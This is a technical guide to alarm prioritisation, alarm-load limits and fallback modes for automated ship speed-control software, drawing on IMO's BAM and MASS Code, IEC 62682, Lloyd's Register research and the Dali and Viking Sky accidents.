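The two speed-data alerts can be warnings because the traffic and depth limits in the ODD make it safe to hold 80 rpm for a while. If the officer has not acknowledged the warning after two minutes, it should become an alarm; BAM allows up to five minutes. A controller without traffic or depth data cannot rely on having that time, so its data faults should be alarms from the start.

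Self-disengagement is harder to rank, but an alarm is a better choice than a warning, provided that it is rare. An engine that holds steady revolutions is no more dangerous than one with an untouched lever, which is how ships have crossed oceans for decades, but the software may have disengaged because the traffic limit no longer holds. A vessel that the radar first detects at 4 miles, closing at 28 knots, would arrive in less than nine minutes. The officer may also still believe that the software will slow the ship. If the software disengages several times a night, the owner should correct the ODD or the sensors instead of lowering the priority. When the officer disengages the software deliberately, the mode display is enough and no alert should sound.

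The alarm for an engine that does not follow its order should activate only if the difference between ordered and actual revolutions persists after a short delay and no limiter explains it. The delay is needed because revolutions always lag behind a change of order and swing in heavy seas. A limiter may also be correctly holding the engine back, in which case the display should show a caution that names the limiter.

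The alarm for a failed handover must call the duty engineer immediately, without waiting to see whether the officer acknowledges it, because the officer cannot transfer control to the ECR without help. For the first several minutes, the emergency stop may be the officer's only way to take power off the propeller.

The last alert comes closest to an emergency alarm, since a ship without controllable propulsion may be in immediate danger. That priority may be justified near the coast. In mid-ocean, however, the crew may have hours to regain control, and a supplier should not add to IMO's list of emergency alarms without the flag state's agreement. It is better to detect the problem before anyone needs the lever. The propulsion control system can check the lever's signal continuously while the software is running and raise an alarm as soon as the signal fails.

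### What the MASS Code adds

Chapter 13 of IMO's MASS Code applies the basic principles of BAM to ships under autonomous or remote operation, including their machinery. It gives these as examples of conditions that need an alert:

- the ship enters a fallback state, or needs to enter one;
- the ship leaves its operational envelope and cannot enter a fallback state;
- equipment fails in a way that affects autonomous or remote functions, or makes the operation much riskier, for example through loss of redundancy;
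- a critical system has left its ODD or is about to;
- something fails at the remote operations centre, such as its power, software or communications.

The Code assigns no priority to any of these, so the owner still needs the rationalisation. The second condition is the most serious because, under chapter 4, a ship outside its envelope and not in a fallback state because of a fault is in an "unsafe state", which could directly cause an accident. The chapter does set one priority: an abnormal condition that affects more than one MASS should be an alarm. This matters in a remote operations centre, where a single software fault could affect several ships at once.

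Chapter 13 repeats BAM's principle that, if practicable, one situation should produce no more than one alert. Without this principle, one failed speed log gives the officer five messages: the log has failed, the controller has lost an input, the comparison with satellite speed has failed, the controller has left its ODD, and the controller has disengaged. A better design gives a single message that grows more urgent: "Speed log lost. Engine holding 80 rpm. Take the lever." This also meets the Code's principle that an alert should give the operator enough information to understand the consequences and choose what to do.

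The words "if practicable" allow for cases where grouping alerts is difficult. The log and the controller often come from different makers and may not share their alerts with each other. The central alert system can group the messages only if someone has set it up to recognize which ones belong together. Grouping can also hide a second fault. If the satellite receiver fails an hour after the log, the officer needs a new alert, because the ship has lost both measurements of its speed. A sensible rule is to combine alerts that have the same cause and need the same response, and to sound the alert again when either changes.

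Under the Code, an audible alert should lead people to where they can deal with the problem, which for a speed controller is beside the lever. Other positions may show the alert, but only the person in charge of the task should be able to acknowledge it. When a failed handover calls both the officer and the duty engineer, the officer should acknowledge the alarm and the engineer should separately confirm the call, so that the engineer can't silence the bridge alarm from a cabin.

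The master should receive alerts at all times. Taken literally, this would wake the master for every caution about a speed plan, and chapter 13 also calls for keeping alerts to a low number. A display in the master's cabin could show every alert but sound only for those that need the master, such as the last two in the table.

### Does the engine room need its own standard?

BAM covers alerts on the bridge, but engine control rooms have no equivalent. After the *Viking Sky* investigation, IMO agreed to develop performance standards for engine control room alert management (ECRAM). Its Sub-Committee on Ship Design and Construction began the work at its twelfth session (SDC 12) in January 2026, and delegates disagreed about where to start.

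Norway proposed minor amendments to BAM so that its principles would apply in the engine control room, according to the Council of the European Union's *12th meeting of the Sub-Committee on Ship Design and Construction* (2026). China suggested improvements to Norway's text. Under the proposal, officers and engineers would use the same four priorities, which helps when an alert passes between them. The change would also be practical because manufacturers already build to BAM and European Union rules on marine equipment already refer to it. The MASS Code takes the same approach for ships within its scope.

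IMarEST (2026), the Institute of Marine Engineering, Science and Technology, objected, telling the sub-committee that aligning the new standard with BAM would be "technically inappropriate". IMO designed BAM for a bridge where someone is always on watch and needs fewer distractions. Engineers are in the control room only some of the time, and they have to diagnose failures, often while one machine's failure sets off alarms on others. IMarEST blames the trouble in engine rooms on poor rationalisation, nuisance alarms, alarms that never clear, alarm floods and weak rules for suppressing alarms. It wants a separate standard that follows IEC 62682. Its technical and policy director, Alasdair Wishart, told Riviera (2026) that a combined standard could introduce new hazards, especially as automation makes ships more complex.

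CLIA, which represents cruise lines, and IMPA, which represents maritime pilots, favoured a similar approach and asked the sub-committee to agree on principles and a road map first. They wanted more attention to how alarms interfere with seafarers' decisions and recommended IEC 62682 as a reference. Denmark submitted an analysis comparing ships' alarm data with that standard. Lloyd's Register's *From research to regulation* describes how the classification society presented its own research at the session as evidence for the discussion rather than as a proposal.

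The engineers have the stronger argument about what goes wrong. BAM has rules for presenting an alert but offers much less guidance on whether the alert should exist. Some of its rules would also work badly during a major failure. At two seconds each, acknowledging the 1,000 or so alarms on *Viking Sky* one by one would have taken more than half an hour. Warnings that nobody had time to acknowledge could have turned into alarms after five minutes. A display showing only BAM's minimum of 20 alerts would have shown about 2% of the alarms at a time.

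Even so, IEC 62682 is not a complete answer, because it was written for settings such as refineries, which also differ from an empty engine control room. A refinery normally has an operator at the control desk day and night. Regulation 51 deals with calling a sleeping engineer, and ECRAM will have to accommodate it. The two approaches also overlap less than the dispute suggests. A standard could use IEC 62682 to decide which alarms exist and how to suppress the rest, and keep BAM's four priorities so that "warning" has the same meaning on the bridge and in the engine room.

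SDC 12 left that choice open. It agreed on a draft outline and a road map, and set up a correspondence group to continue the work until SDC 13 in 2027, according to DNV's *IMO Sub-Committee on ship design and construction (SDC 12)* (2026). Under the road map, the standards are due by 2028. IMO will then consider whether to amend the 2025 Code on Alerts and Indicators to match.

A speed controller sends alerts to both the bridge and the engineers, so its supplier cannot wait to see what priorities ECRAM sets. For now, alerts that reach the bridge should follow BAM, and the engineers should see the same priority for the same event. The owner should also keep the rationalisation record for each alert. If ECRAM brings in different priorities, the owner can use the recorded consequences and response times to reassign each alert's priority without repeating the whole review.

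## Keeping alarms within what a watchkeeper can handle

Correct priorities help only while someone has time to read the alerts. *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry* (Schliemann-Haug, Hemmingsen and Kloch, 2025) reports 4,691 alarms in ten minutes on one cruise ship, about eight a second. Even if the designers had ranked every alarm correctly and given only 5% the highest priority, the share that process industries aim for, the engineers would have received about 235 top-priority alarms, one every 2.6 seconds.

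Much lower rates can also cause trouble. Schliemann-Haug (2024), in *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry*, recounts the blackout of the liner *Queen Mary 2*, in which the engineer on watch was getting about one alarm a minute from the main automation system and more from another. British investigators thought this had probably overwhelmed the engineer, who did not act on alarms from the propulsion motors. After a fire on the ferry *Stena Scandica*, the crew took about 45 minutes to notice that the emergency switchboard had no power, although the alarm system had reported it among many other failures.

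Crews also stop paying attention to the categories. None of the officers and engineers Schliemann-Haug interviewed distinguished IMO's alarms from its warnings, even when he reminded them of the terms. He followed their usage, so his figures for bridge alarms include warnings.

### Where the limits come from

In 1994, operators at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales struggled with an accident as alarms sounded every two or three seconds for hours. Partly in response, Britain's Health and Safety Executive commissioned a study of 15 plants and 96 operators. That study led to EEMUA 191, a guide that an association of industrial equipment users published in 1999. A 2009 American standard drew on the guide and formed part of the basis for IEC 62682, which first appeared in 2014.

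EEMUA 191 gives a simple formula for the workload:

W = R × T

The share of an operator's time that alarms take up (W) is the average rate of alarms (R) multiplied by the average time needed to deal with one (T). If an alarm sounds every minute and takes 30 seconds to deal with, alarms take up half the operator's time.

In the 2014 edition of IEC 62682, an average of about six alarms an hour is very likely to be acceptable, and about twelve is the most an operator can manage. Such low limits are realistic because an engineer may have to walk to a machine and check it. If we assume this takes five minutes, six alarms an hour would take half the engineer's time and twelve would take all of it.

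The table applies the standard's measures to an invented day on the sample ship. The log for that day has 1,100 entries. Each of the 312 alarms has three entries, one when it sounds, one when someone acknowledges it and one when it clears. The other 164 entries are commands and changes of status.

| Measure | Sample ship | IEC 62682 (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms in the day | 312 | About 144; at most 288 |
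| Average per hour | 13 | About 6; at most 12 |
| Hours with more than 30 alarms | 2 of 24 (8%) | About 1% |
| Most alarms in ten minutes | 46 | 10 |
| Share from the ten most frequent alarms | 200 of 312 (64%) | At most 5% |

A loose connection in one bilge sensor caused 120 of the alarms. Repairing it would cut the average to a manageable 8 an hour, but it would not reduce the 46 alarms that a generator trip set off in the worst ten minutes. At two minutes each, those alarms would take 92 minutes to handle. The standard defines a flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes, and floods usually need different remedies from a high average.

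One day of data is too little for a fair judgement. The standard calls for at least 30 days, and 1% of the hours in 30 days is about seven hours.

The limits also assume that someone is always in the control room. On a ship with an unattended machinery space, six alarms an hour would mean 48 between 22:00 and 06:00, and the duty engineer would get no sleep. Schliemann-Haug and colleagues suggest instead that, on these ships, 95% of all periods of four to six hours should pass without an alarm. A new ship has to run unattended for roughly that long during its sea trials.

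### What Lloyd's Register measured on ships

Both papers come from research at Lloyd's Register. For the first study, Schliemann-Haug's team collected questionnaires from 65 watchkeepers on 15 ships run by ten companies, mostly through interviews on board. The team chose well-run ships, with no detentions in the past three years and flags with good safety records, reasoning that any problem found there probably exists on worse ships too.

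That is a fair way to show that a problem exists, but it cannot give an average for the world fleet. Five of the 15 ships were cruise ships, which have a lot of equipment unrelated to propulsion. None were container ships or bulk carriers, two of the types most likely to carry a speed controller.

The watchkeepers said that about 29% of their ten most typical alarms required action, compared with 26% in the British plants in the 1990s. Among the engineers, 53% said that during a major failure they always or mostly had to accept alarms without having time to read them.

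The researchers also counted alarms by hand on the bridges of two sister cruise ships, both of which complied with IMO's Bridge Alert Management standard. On a voyage of almost 16 hours, the first ship's bridge had 352 alarms. The propulsion control panel produced 59 of them, about one in six. The second ship's bridge had only 105 on a similar voyage, partly because its captain had chosen less sensitive settings for the radar and electronic chart.

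While the first ship passed through the Strait of Gibraltar at night, 163 alarms sounded in 2 hours 41 minutes. The officers guessed there had been 50 to 70. They were navigating mainly by looking out of the window, and a quartermaster went round muting the alarms.

The second study used the automation logs of 11 ships. Lloyd's Register describes the data as 40 million "alarm-related events" from just over 2,000 days. The conference paper says 2,000 hours, which appears to be a mistake. The 40 million events work out to about 20,000 per ship per day, but the busiest cruise ship averaged only about 2,500 alarms a day. Most of the events were therefore not new alarms, and articles that count every event as an alarm overstate the load by a factor of about eight or more.

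The load was still heavy. Two other cruise ships averaged about 1,850 alarms a day, while two ferries met the standard's target for average rates. None of the 11 ships stayed within the limit of ten alarms in ten minutes. The lowest peak was 21, on a product tanker, and the highest was the 4,691 on a cruise ship. At 30 seconds per alarm, that peak would have taken one engineer about 39 hours to handle.

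The highest daily average was 2,600 alarms, which The Maritime Executive's *LR* (2026) incorrectly gives as a peak. The busiest ship's worst day had about 22,500. The article also reports that fewer than half the ships kept within 30 alarms an hour, which it describes as best practice on shore. Under IEC 62682, however, only about 1% of hours should exceed 30 alarms. A ship that averaged 29 an hour would meet a simple limit of 30 but have almost five times the target average.

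Lloyd's Register reports that alarms disturbed about 63% of typical rest periods (22:00 to 06:00) on the five ships with unattended machinery spaces. Three of these ships had alarms on 83 to 94% of nights, while an offshore vessel and the product tanker had them on 30% and 38%. Engineers may have been on watch anyway on some of those nights, but the two quieter ships suggest that the others could do much better.

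The ten most frequent alarms on each ship made up 12 to 90% of its total, with an average of 39%. On one cruise ship, the treatment plant for the spa pool set off 97,215 alarms in a year. That is 266 a day, almost the standard's manageable total for the whole ship.

One of the researchers spent seven days on that ship working through its ten most frequent alarms with the engineers. They dealt with six, which had accounted for about 21% of the alarms in the previous six months. The owner later dealt with the other four, which had accounted for a further 27%. These reductions are estimated from past logs and assume that the repairs last and no new alarms replace the old ones. Lloyd's Register's *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* (2025) reports that the same approach reduced alarms on a second cruise ship by 32% in its first week.

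### Cutting the load without hiding a fault

Crews already find ways to quiet alarms. One captain wrote that putting electrical tape over the alarm speaker had been about the only way to do it. Engineers often silence an alarm without acknowledging it, and on some systems it then cannot sound again, even if the fault gets worse. During one cruise ship's departure, observers noticed 42 alarms, and the watchkeeper silenced 34 of them. The log recorded 106 alarms for the same departure.

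Designers can make alarms more manageable, often with methods from other industries. *Lessons in alarm management for well operations* (2024), from the oil and gas producers' association IOGP, covers delays, chatter detection and several kinds of suppression. Any of these methods can hide a real fault if used carelessly.

**Removing alarms that need no action.** The crew should repair the cause before changing the alarm. On the cruise ship with the spa pool, temperature alarms for the tanks that collect condensed steam kept sounding because someone had fitted two valves incorrectly, which made their controllers work backwards. Deleting the alarms would have left the fault in place.

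After the repairs, the owner can remove alarms that never call for a response, unless a rule requires them. Without those alarms, a slow fault could go unnoticed. For example, a bilge pump starting a little more often each week may be the first sign of a leak. The system should therefore keep recording the measurements behind the removed alarms, and an engineer should review the trends.

**Delays and deadbands.** An alarm chatters when a measurement keeps crossing its limit. Suppose an oil tank has a low-level alarm at 40%, and the ship's roll swings the reading between 38% and 42% every 12 seconds. The alarm sounds 300 times an hour. With a deadband, it clears only when the level rises above 45%, so it sounds once. Because the alarm then stays active, it does not sound again if the level keeps falling, so the tank needs a second alarm at a lower level.

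A delay of 20 seconds would stop this alarm, because the reading never stays below 40% for that long. This could hide a real shortage. On *Viking Sky*, the low-oil alarms cleared within seconds, but the tanks were low. It is safer to average the level over several rolls and raise one alert if the reading crosses the limit repeatedly. A delay must also be shorter than the time available to respond, so a ten-second delay is useless for low oil pressure if the engine shuts down after four seconds.

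**Suppression by machinery state.** Oil pressure is normally low in a stopped engine, so the alarm system can suppress the low-pressure alarm until the engine starts. But if the system wrongly registers a running engine as stopped, the crew get no alarm when oil pressure drops. The system should require two independent signs that the engine has stopped, such as zero shaft speed and zero fuel, and restore the alarm if they disagree. The automatic slow-down and shutdown must keep working while the alarm is suppressed, even where they share sensors with the alarms, a problem that ABS's *Alarm Management* warns about.

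After a blackout, dozens of pumps stop, and each may raise an alarm. The system can suppress the alarms that a loss of power always causes, but it should still sound one for anything that should have started but did not. On *Stena Scandica*, this rule could have made the dead emergency switchboard easier to notice.

**Grouping by cause.** Under IEC 62923-1, the technical standard for bridge alert management, each situation should have a single alert about the function the officer has lost, and the underlying causes should make no extra sound. Designers should list in advance which alerts belong to a group so that it doesn't hide a second fault, and any alert not on the list should sound separately.

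When many alarms sound at once, the display can keep the earliest one at the top of the screen so that engineers know where to start looking. But the earliest alarm may come from the fastest sensor, and the alarm for the real cause may appear several seconds later. The order may also be wrong if two systems' clocks differ by a second. All systems should use the same clock, and the screen should show the first five or so alarms with their times, under a heading such as "first detected" instead of "cause".

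An engineer who is waiting for a spare part can shelve a known false alarm, which removes it from the active list for a set time. The main risk is that the crew forgets about it, especially when another engineer takes over. The alarm should return automatically at the end of the watch, or immediately if the measurement gets worse. The display should show which alarms are shelved, who shelved them and why. Alarms that warn of a shutdown should not be shelved, because nobody can know in advance that the next one will be false.

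ABS also sees potential for machine learning to filter out irrelevant alerts. But a model that learned from what crews ignore might hide the alarms they were wrong to ignore. A safer use is to have the model search old logs for nuisance alarms and let human reviewers decide which to suppress. Fixed rules can then suppress those alarms on board.

### One failed sensor, one message

A speed controller can switch on and off repeatedly at the limits of its operational design domain (ODD). Keeping it off until the officer switches it on again prevents repeated disengagement alarms, but the advance warning of an ODD limit needs its own deadband. After warning that the limit is 15 minutes away, the controller should not repeat the warning unless the estimated time to the limit has first risen above, say, 30 minutes.

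Alarm floods are harder to prevent because the controller depends on measurements that other systems also use. Suppose the sample ship is making 14 knots at 80 rpm when a wire breaks in the scavenge-air pressure sensor. Without that reading, the governor's scavenge-air limiter caps fuel at 40% of the full-load amount. Fuel rises roughly with the square of the revolutions, so the engine, rated at 95 rpm, slows to about 60 rpm (95 × √0.40) and the ship to about 10.5 knots.

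If each system reports separately, the crew might receive these messages:

| Seconds after the break | System | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Engine alarm system | Scavenge-air pressure low |
| 0 | Propulsion control system | Scavenge-air sensor signal invalid |
| 1 | Propulsion control system | Fuel limiter active |
| 20 | Speed controller | Engine not following order |
| 20 | Speed controller | Outside operational design domain |
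| 20 | Speed controller | Disengaged |
| 60 | Speed controller | Late arrival expected |

The officer sees seven messages from three systems and could reasonably think that the engine, the governor and the software have all failed. The messages omit the most important fact, which is that the lever cannot restore the speed either, because the limiter applies to every order.

The bridge needs one alarm that reads "Engine limited to 60 rpm. Air sensor fault. Software off, use lever. Engineer called." It should have the same priority as the most urgent message it replaces. The duty engineer needs a different text for the same event, reading "Scavenge-air sensor failed. Limiter holding fuel at 40%." The seven original messages should remain available below these summaries, in time order, for whoever makes the repair.

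To send that message at once, the propulsion control system has to disconnect the speed controller as soon as it detects the invalid signal. If the controller ran for another 20 seconds before detecting the missing revolutions, the officer would get a second alarm with a new instruction. The alarm system can add the later messages to the group silently because they require no further action.

The alarm system must also distinguish a broken sensor from a real loss of air, such as a turbocharger failure. Many sensors send a small current even when they measure zero, so no current means a broken wire. The system should report a sensor fault only if the signal is outside its valid range and the turbocharger is running at normal speed. If the reading is low but valid, the message should be "Air pressure low", and the engineer should treat it as real until a local gauge shows otherwise. A broken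 wire is not expected to cause a high exhaust temperature, so a high exhaust temperature should always sound its own alarm.

The grouping rules belong in the ship's alarm system because, if they ran on the speed controller's computer, a crash of that computer would disable them just when they were needed. If the alarm system cannot determine which messages belong together, it should show all seven, since the crew can still find the fault among them, even if the number of messages is confusing.

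## Designing the fallback modes

Fallback modes are simpler ways of running the engine after the crew lose or reject the speed controller. The designer has to decide what the engine does from when the message "Software off, use lever" appears until someone takes the lever, and what the crew do if the lever fails too. Stopping the engine is often the wrong choice at sea.

### Why a stopped engine is often dangerous

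A factory machine is usually safe once it stops, but a ship keeps moving after its engine stops, and its rudder works poorly without the flow from the propeller. The container ship *Dali* was moving at 8.9 knots when it lost power in Baltimore in March 2024. According to the NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025), the ship hit the bridge about four minutes later, still at 6.4 knots. Its engine had been off for almost all of that time, and its bow had been running through mud for the last minute.

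Once a ship has lost its speed, wind and current move it, as happened to *Viking Sky*. A drifting ship also tends to lie side-on to the waves and roll, which makes it harder to repair the engine.

The engine may not restart easily either. A large diesel starts on compressed air, and each attempt uses some of it. SOLAS limits the number of automatic attempts so that engineers still have air to start the engine locally. On a ship that gets its electricity from a shaft generator, stopping the engine can also cause a blackout.

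Stopping the engine makes sense if the ship has plenty of room to drift, or if the engine is driving the ship into danger and nobody can slow it any other way.

### Seven modes for a speed controller

The table lists the modes for the sample ship, starting with the one that changes least.

| Mode | Trigger | Action | How long it can last | What it depends on | Way back to normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
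| Hold the last order | Lost signal, sensor disagreement or ODD exit | The propulsion control system keeps the revolutions steady and alerts the officer | Minutes, while the water ahead is clear | Propulsion control system and governor | The officer takes the lever |
| Fixed revolutions set by the crew | The software will be off for hours | The officer chooses a figure, such as 75 rpm, and leaves it | Days in open water, with a proper lookout | The same equipment, plus the lever | Repair and test the software, then switch it on |
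| Manual lever | Traffic, confined water or distrust | The officer orders every change | No fixed limit | The same equipment, and an officer with time to attend to the speed | As above |
| ECR control | The lever or its cable fails | An engineer carries out the bridge's orders | As long as engineers can staff the room | Engineers, a voice link and the propulsion control system | Repair the lever, match it to the revolutions and transfer control |
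| Local control | The propulsion control system fails | An engineer runs the engine from the stand beside it | Hours, because the work is noisy and tiring | Engineers, a voice link and, on an electronic engine, its control units | Repair the system, test it at low power and transfer control |
| Reduced propulsion | A machinery fault leaves less power | Whoever has control orders a lower load | Until the repair, if the ship can still steer | Enough thrust for the weather | Raise the load in steps |
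| Controlled stop or anchoring | The engine has to stop, or nobody can control it | Slow down and find room or an anchorage first, if possible | Until the room runs out or the anchor drags | Depth, seabed, weather and people at the anchor | Restart and test the engine before raising the anchor |

The crew should go straight to the first mode on the list that suits the water ahead and does not depend on whatever has failed. They can combine reduced propulsion with any of the control positions.

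"Hold the last order" is better defined as holding the shaft's actual speed than the speed the software last ordered. Suppose the software has ordered 80 rpm, but a limiter is keeping the shaft at 70 rpm in heavy seas when the software fails. If the propulsion control system holds the 80 rpm order, the engine will speed up by itself when the limiter releases.

A failing cable may also corrupt orders before it goes dead. The software's orders can change the revolutions by no more than 1 rpm per minute, so two minutes of bad orders can change them by only 2 rpm before the hold begins.

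The operational design domain (ODD) limits how long the hold can last. On the sample ship, the software may run only if no other ship is likely to come close in the next 30 minutes, so the hold can rely on that forecast for half an hour at most. If nobody responds, the system should wake the master and the duty engineer within a few minutes. It should not stop the engine, because if an officer has collapsed, a drifting ship would be a second emergency.

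Running at fixed revolutions uses the same equipment as leaving the lever untouched, but a person has chosen the engine speed. After a failure, the engine holds a speed that the software picked, perhaps because of a false reading, so the officer should soon choose a new one. Because the officer orders revolutions instead of ship speed, this mode does not need the speed log.

ECR and local control both occupy crew members. A single duty engineer cannot run the engine from the local stand and trace the fault at the same time, so the officer should have a second engineer woken as soon as either mode looks likely to last.

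### The SOLAS rule on preset thrust

SOLAS requires an alarm when the remote control system fails. The propeller must then hold its preset speed and direction of thrust until local control is working, unless the flag state considers this impracticable. These requirements appear in regulations 31 and 49 of chapter II-1, in the text that the U.S. Coast Guard reprinted.

The regulations give no reason for holding the thrust, but the rule suits ships that spend most of their time at a steady speed in open water. A broken control cable does not mean the engine is faulty. If the engine stopped whenever the controls failed, a minor electrical fault would leave the ship adrift. Holding the thrust preserves the steering and gives an engineer time to reach the controls.

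The rule covers the remote control system but does not mention software that sends orders to it. The same default suits that software, as long as the preset speed is taken from the engine's current revolutions rather than the lever's position.

A failure of the governor itself is harder to handle, because the system may then be able to lock only the fuel setting. Engine speed will vary with the load, and if waves lift the propeller partly out of the water, the engine may race and trip its overspeed protection. Engineers should therefore take local control quickly when the fuel setting is locked.

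Holding the thrust is dangerous whenever the ship will soon need to change speed. The clearest example is a ship backing away from a berth. If the remote control fails at 4 knots, the propeller will keep pulling the ship backwards, and it will travel about 250 metres in the next two minutes. A ship moving ahead towards a lock, a sharp bend or a crossing ferry has the same problem.

The rule governs only what the equipment does by itself, so the officer can still end the hold. The emergency stop must work independently of the bridge control system, so it should still be available. But the officer will need it much less if an engineer can take over promptly, which may take less than a minute if someone is already in the ECR but could take a quarter of an hour if the engineer is asleep. The simplest way to make the SOLAS default safer is therefore to staff the ECR before the ship reaches any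 place where holding would be dangerous.

### Failure and distrust

Equipment can detect when a signal disappears, two sensors disagree, or the ship leaves the controller's ODD. The propulsion control system can then start the hold without waiting for anyone. It responds the same way to an ODD exit even if nothing is broken.

An officer may distrust the software even when no check has found a fault. Suppose the software slows the propeller from 80 to 72 rpm on a clear night and the officer cannot see why. The sensor readings are consistent, and the software passes its own checks. The officer may be wrong, as the software may just be avoiding an early arrival.

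The fallback should still accept the officer's decision at once, without requiring a reason or a diagnostic test. Proving that the decision is right would take time, and most of the evidence would come from the equipment the officer doubts. A mistaken rejection wastes only a little fuel.

If the officer distrusts the AI, control should go straight to the lever. Holding the present speed is a reasonable response to a lost signal, but it makes little sense if that speed is what worries the officer.

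The crew then have to decide which equipment they doubt and choose a mode that bypasses all of it. If they doubt only the software, the lever is enough. If the displayed revolutions do not match the sound and vibration of the engine, they also have reason to doubt the propulsion control system. The ECR normally shares that system, so the engineers should go to local control.

Returning the software to control also depends on why it was removed. A failed part can be repaired and tested, but if an officer took over because they distrusted the software, there may be nothing to repair, and another passed self-check would not explain what the officer saw. A sensible approach in that case is to run the software for a watch or two with its output disconnected, while the display shows what it would have ordered. If the orders make sense, the master can allow it back into control. If the software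 was right the first time, the supplier should make the display show its reasons more clearly.

### One broken cable in two places

Suppose a single cable carries both the lever's orders and the software's from the bridge to the propulsion control system. It breaks while the sample ship is running at 84 rpm and making 15 knots over the ground (about 460 metres a minute) with a slight following current. The alarm sounds and the engine holds 84 rpm, as SOLAS requires.

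| | Open sea at night | Narrow channel |
|---|---|---|
| Who was setting the speed | The software | The officer, because the water is too shallow for the software |
| What lies ahead | Clear water for at least an hour | A bend 1,400 metres away, which the officer meant to take at 10 knots |
| Time available | At least an hour | Three minutes |
| Engineer reaches the ECR | After 15 minutes | Already there |
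| Distance covered before the ECR takes control | 6.9 kilometres | About 350 metres |
| Right mode | Hold, then ECR control at the same speed | ECR control within a minute, then reduced speed |

In the open sea, the hold is enough. The engineer can take control in the ECR, leave the revolutions unchanged and look for the break.

In the channel, the officer takes about 15 seconds to read the alarm and find that the lever does not work, and another 30 to agree the transfer with the engineer. The engineer then reduces to 57 rpm, which gives about 10 knots and stays above the barred speed range. A loaded ship slows gradually, so it will still be going faster than 10 knots at the bend. It will be slower than it would have been without the reduction, though, and the propeller will still be sending water over the rudder.

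If the ECR had been empty, the 15-minute wait would have been about five times as long as the time the ship had. The officer would have had to either hold 84 rpm, which keeps good steering but brings the ship in fast, or stop the engine, which makes steering worse and barely reduces the arrival speed. Holding 84 rpm is probably better if the ship can make the bend at 15 knots. If a closed lock gate or another ship blocks the way, the officer should stop the engine and anchor.

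### Degraded states, fallback states and contingency plans

The MASS Code sorts such situations by their effect on the whole ship. Under section 8.3.3, one function can leave its ODD while the ship stays within its operational envelope (OE), which IMO calls a degraded state. For example, the ship is in a degraded state and can continue its voyage if the speed log fails, the software disengages and an officer takes the lever.

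If the ship cannot stay within its OE, section 8.4 requires it to enter a fallback state that the designers defined in advance. Suppose a ship with nobody on board may operate only while a remote operations centre can control it. If the data link fails, its fallback state might be to slow down and circle in a safe area until the link returns.

Section 8.5 calls for a contingency plan. If the circling ship's engine also fails, the plan might be to anchor and send for a tug.

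A fallback mode is therefore different from a fallback state. Holding 80 rpm in mid-ocean with an officer on the bridge is a fallback mode within a degraded state. On a ship with no crew and no data link, holding 80 rpm could form part of a fallback state. The Code is inconsistent once, in section 9.6.2, where it uses "fallback state" for a system that keeps running at reduced performance. The definition in chapter 4, which refers to the whole ship, is safer to follow.

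Section 8.4 sets several conditions for a fallback state:

- the designers must define how the ship enters and recovers from it, and be able to test both;
- it must not make the ship's condition worse or create an intolerable risk;
- the ship should notify the crew and remote operators when it enters the state and while it remains there;
- if the risk assessment calls for it, more than one independent fallback state should be available at any time.

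The last condition is the most demanding. A ship may have both "stop and drift" and "stop and anchor" on its list of fallbacks, but in water too deep for its anchor, only the first is available. The record that accompanies the ship's certificate has a table for each fallback state's entry conditions and response, and also includes the order in which the ship should try them. An owner should check that list against each part of the route.

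Chapter 24 extends the requirement to the machinery. Machinery and electrical installations should be able to keep the autonomous and remote functions running in normal operation, fallback states and emergencies (section 24.2.3). The electricity supply should do the same in normal operation and fallback states, and essential systems should keep working in an emergency for as long as SOLAS specifies (section 24.2.4). The machinery should also support the fallback states and tolerate a lost or weak data link (section 24.2.5).

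The designer has to identify the equipment, such as pumps, that each fallback state depends on. A ship that circles at low speed needs fuel, cooling water, lubricating oil and steering, and each of these needs electricity. A ship that relies on anchoring needs a way to release the anchor, and under section 23.2.5 this should be possible autonomously or remotely.

### Minimum risk conditions

In their study for EMSA, Øie and colleagues of DNV GL use another term, minimum risk condition (MRC), which they define as as safe a state as possible for a ship to enter when technical failures or human error prevent it from continuing normal operations. They recommend defining an MRC for every critical failure or outside event that could escalate to an unacceptable outcome.

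An MRC and a fallback state serve much the same purpose. The phrase "as safe as possible" is more accurate, since a ship adrift in a gale may be in its minimum risk condition and still in serious danger. The Code is stricter because it rules out any fallback state with an intolerable risk. It also distinguishes a degraded state from a fallback state by whether the ship is still within its OE, which is a clearer test for designers than "normal operations".

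The study goes further than the Code on fleets, recommending that all three of its unmanned ships enter an MRC if their control centre becomes unavailable. It also recommends that the centre have an emergency stop button that puts the whole fleet into an MRC. The name "emergency stop" is misleading, because the safest condition for one of the ships might be to keep moving.

Another recommendation is that a critical event on one ship should automatically send the others into an MRC. This frees the operators to deal with the emergency, and it makes sense if the cause might be a software fault that all three ships share. But if the cause is a broken fuel pipe on one ship, the rule puts the two unaffected ships into an abnormal state as well. An alternative would be to send the other ships into an MRC only when the cause is shared or the operators cannot supervise them.

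### The *Dali* and its two blackouts

On the night of 26 March 2024, the *Dali*, a 300-metre container ship, was leaving Baltimore with two pilots and 21 crew. Its bow was about 975 metres from the Francis Scott Key Bridge when the ship lost electrical power. It struck one of the bridge's piers, the bridge collapsed, and six road workers died.

The ship's generators fed a high-voltage switchboard. A transformer reduced the voltage for a second switchboard, which supplied the lighting and most of the pumps. The fault began at a signal wire that had not gone fully into its terminal because of a label around its end. When the connection failed, the breaker that fed the transformer opened.

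| Time | Before impact | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 01:25:00 | 4 min 9 s | The breaker opens. Low-voltage power fails, and the steering, cooling and fuel pumps stop |
| 01:25:08 | 4 min 1 s | The main engine shuts down because of low cooling water pressure |
| 01:25:58 | 3 min 11 s | An electrician closes the breakers by hand. Two steering pumps restart |
| 01:26:10 | 2 min 59 s | The emergency generator connects and supplies the third steering pump |
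| 01:27:02 | 2 min 7 s | The senior pilot orders the port anchor |
| 01:27:04 | 2 min 5 s | The two running generators, short of fuel, disconnect. The second blackout begins |
| 01:27:07 | 2 min 2 s | A standby generator connects automatically |
| 01:27:36 | 1 min 33 s | The electrician closes the breakers for the other transformer, restoring low-voltage power |
| 01:28:59 | 10 s | The voyage recorder picks up the sound of the anchor chain |
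| 01:29:09 | 0 | The ship hits the pier |

The generators kept running through the first blackout, but their fuel pump stopped. The crew had been supplying the two generators with a flushing pump, which is meant for cleaning the pipes during maintenance. It had no standby and could not restart by itself, so someone had to go down two decks and start it by hand. The proper fuel pumps would have restarted automatically, but the crew had not used them for at least seven months because cleaning the old fuel out of the system would have taken days.

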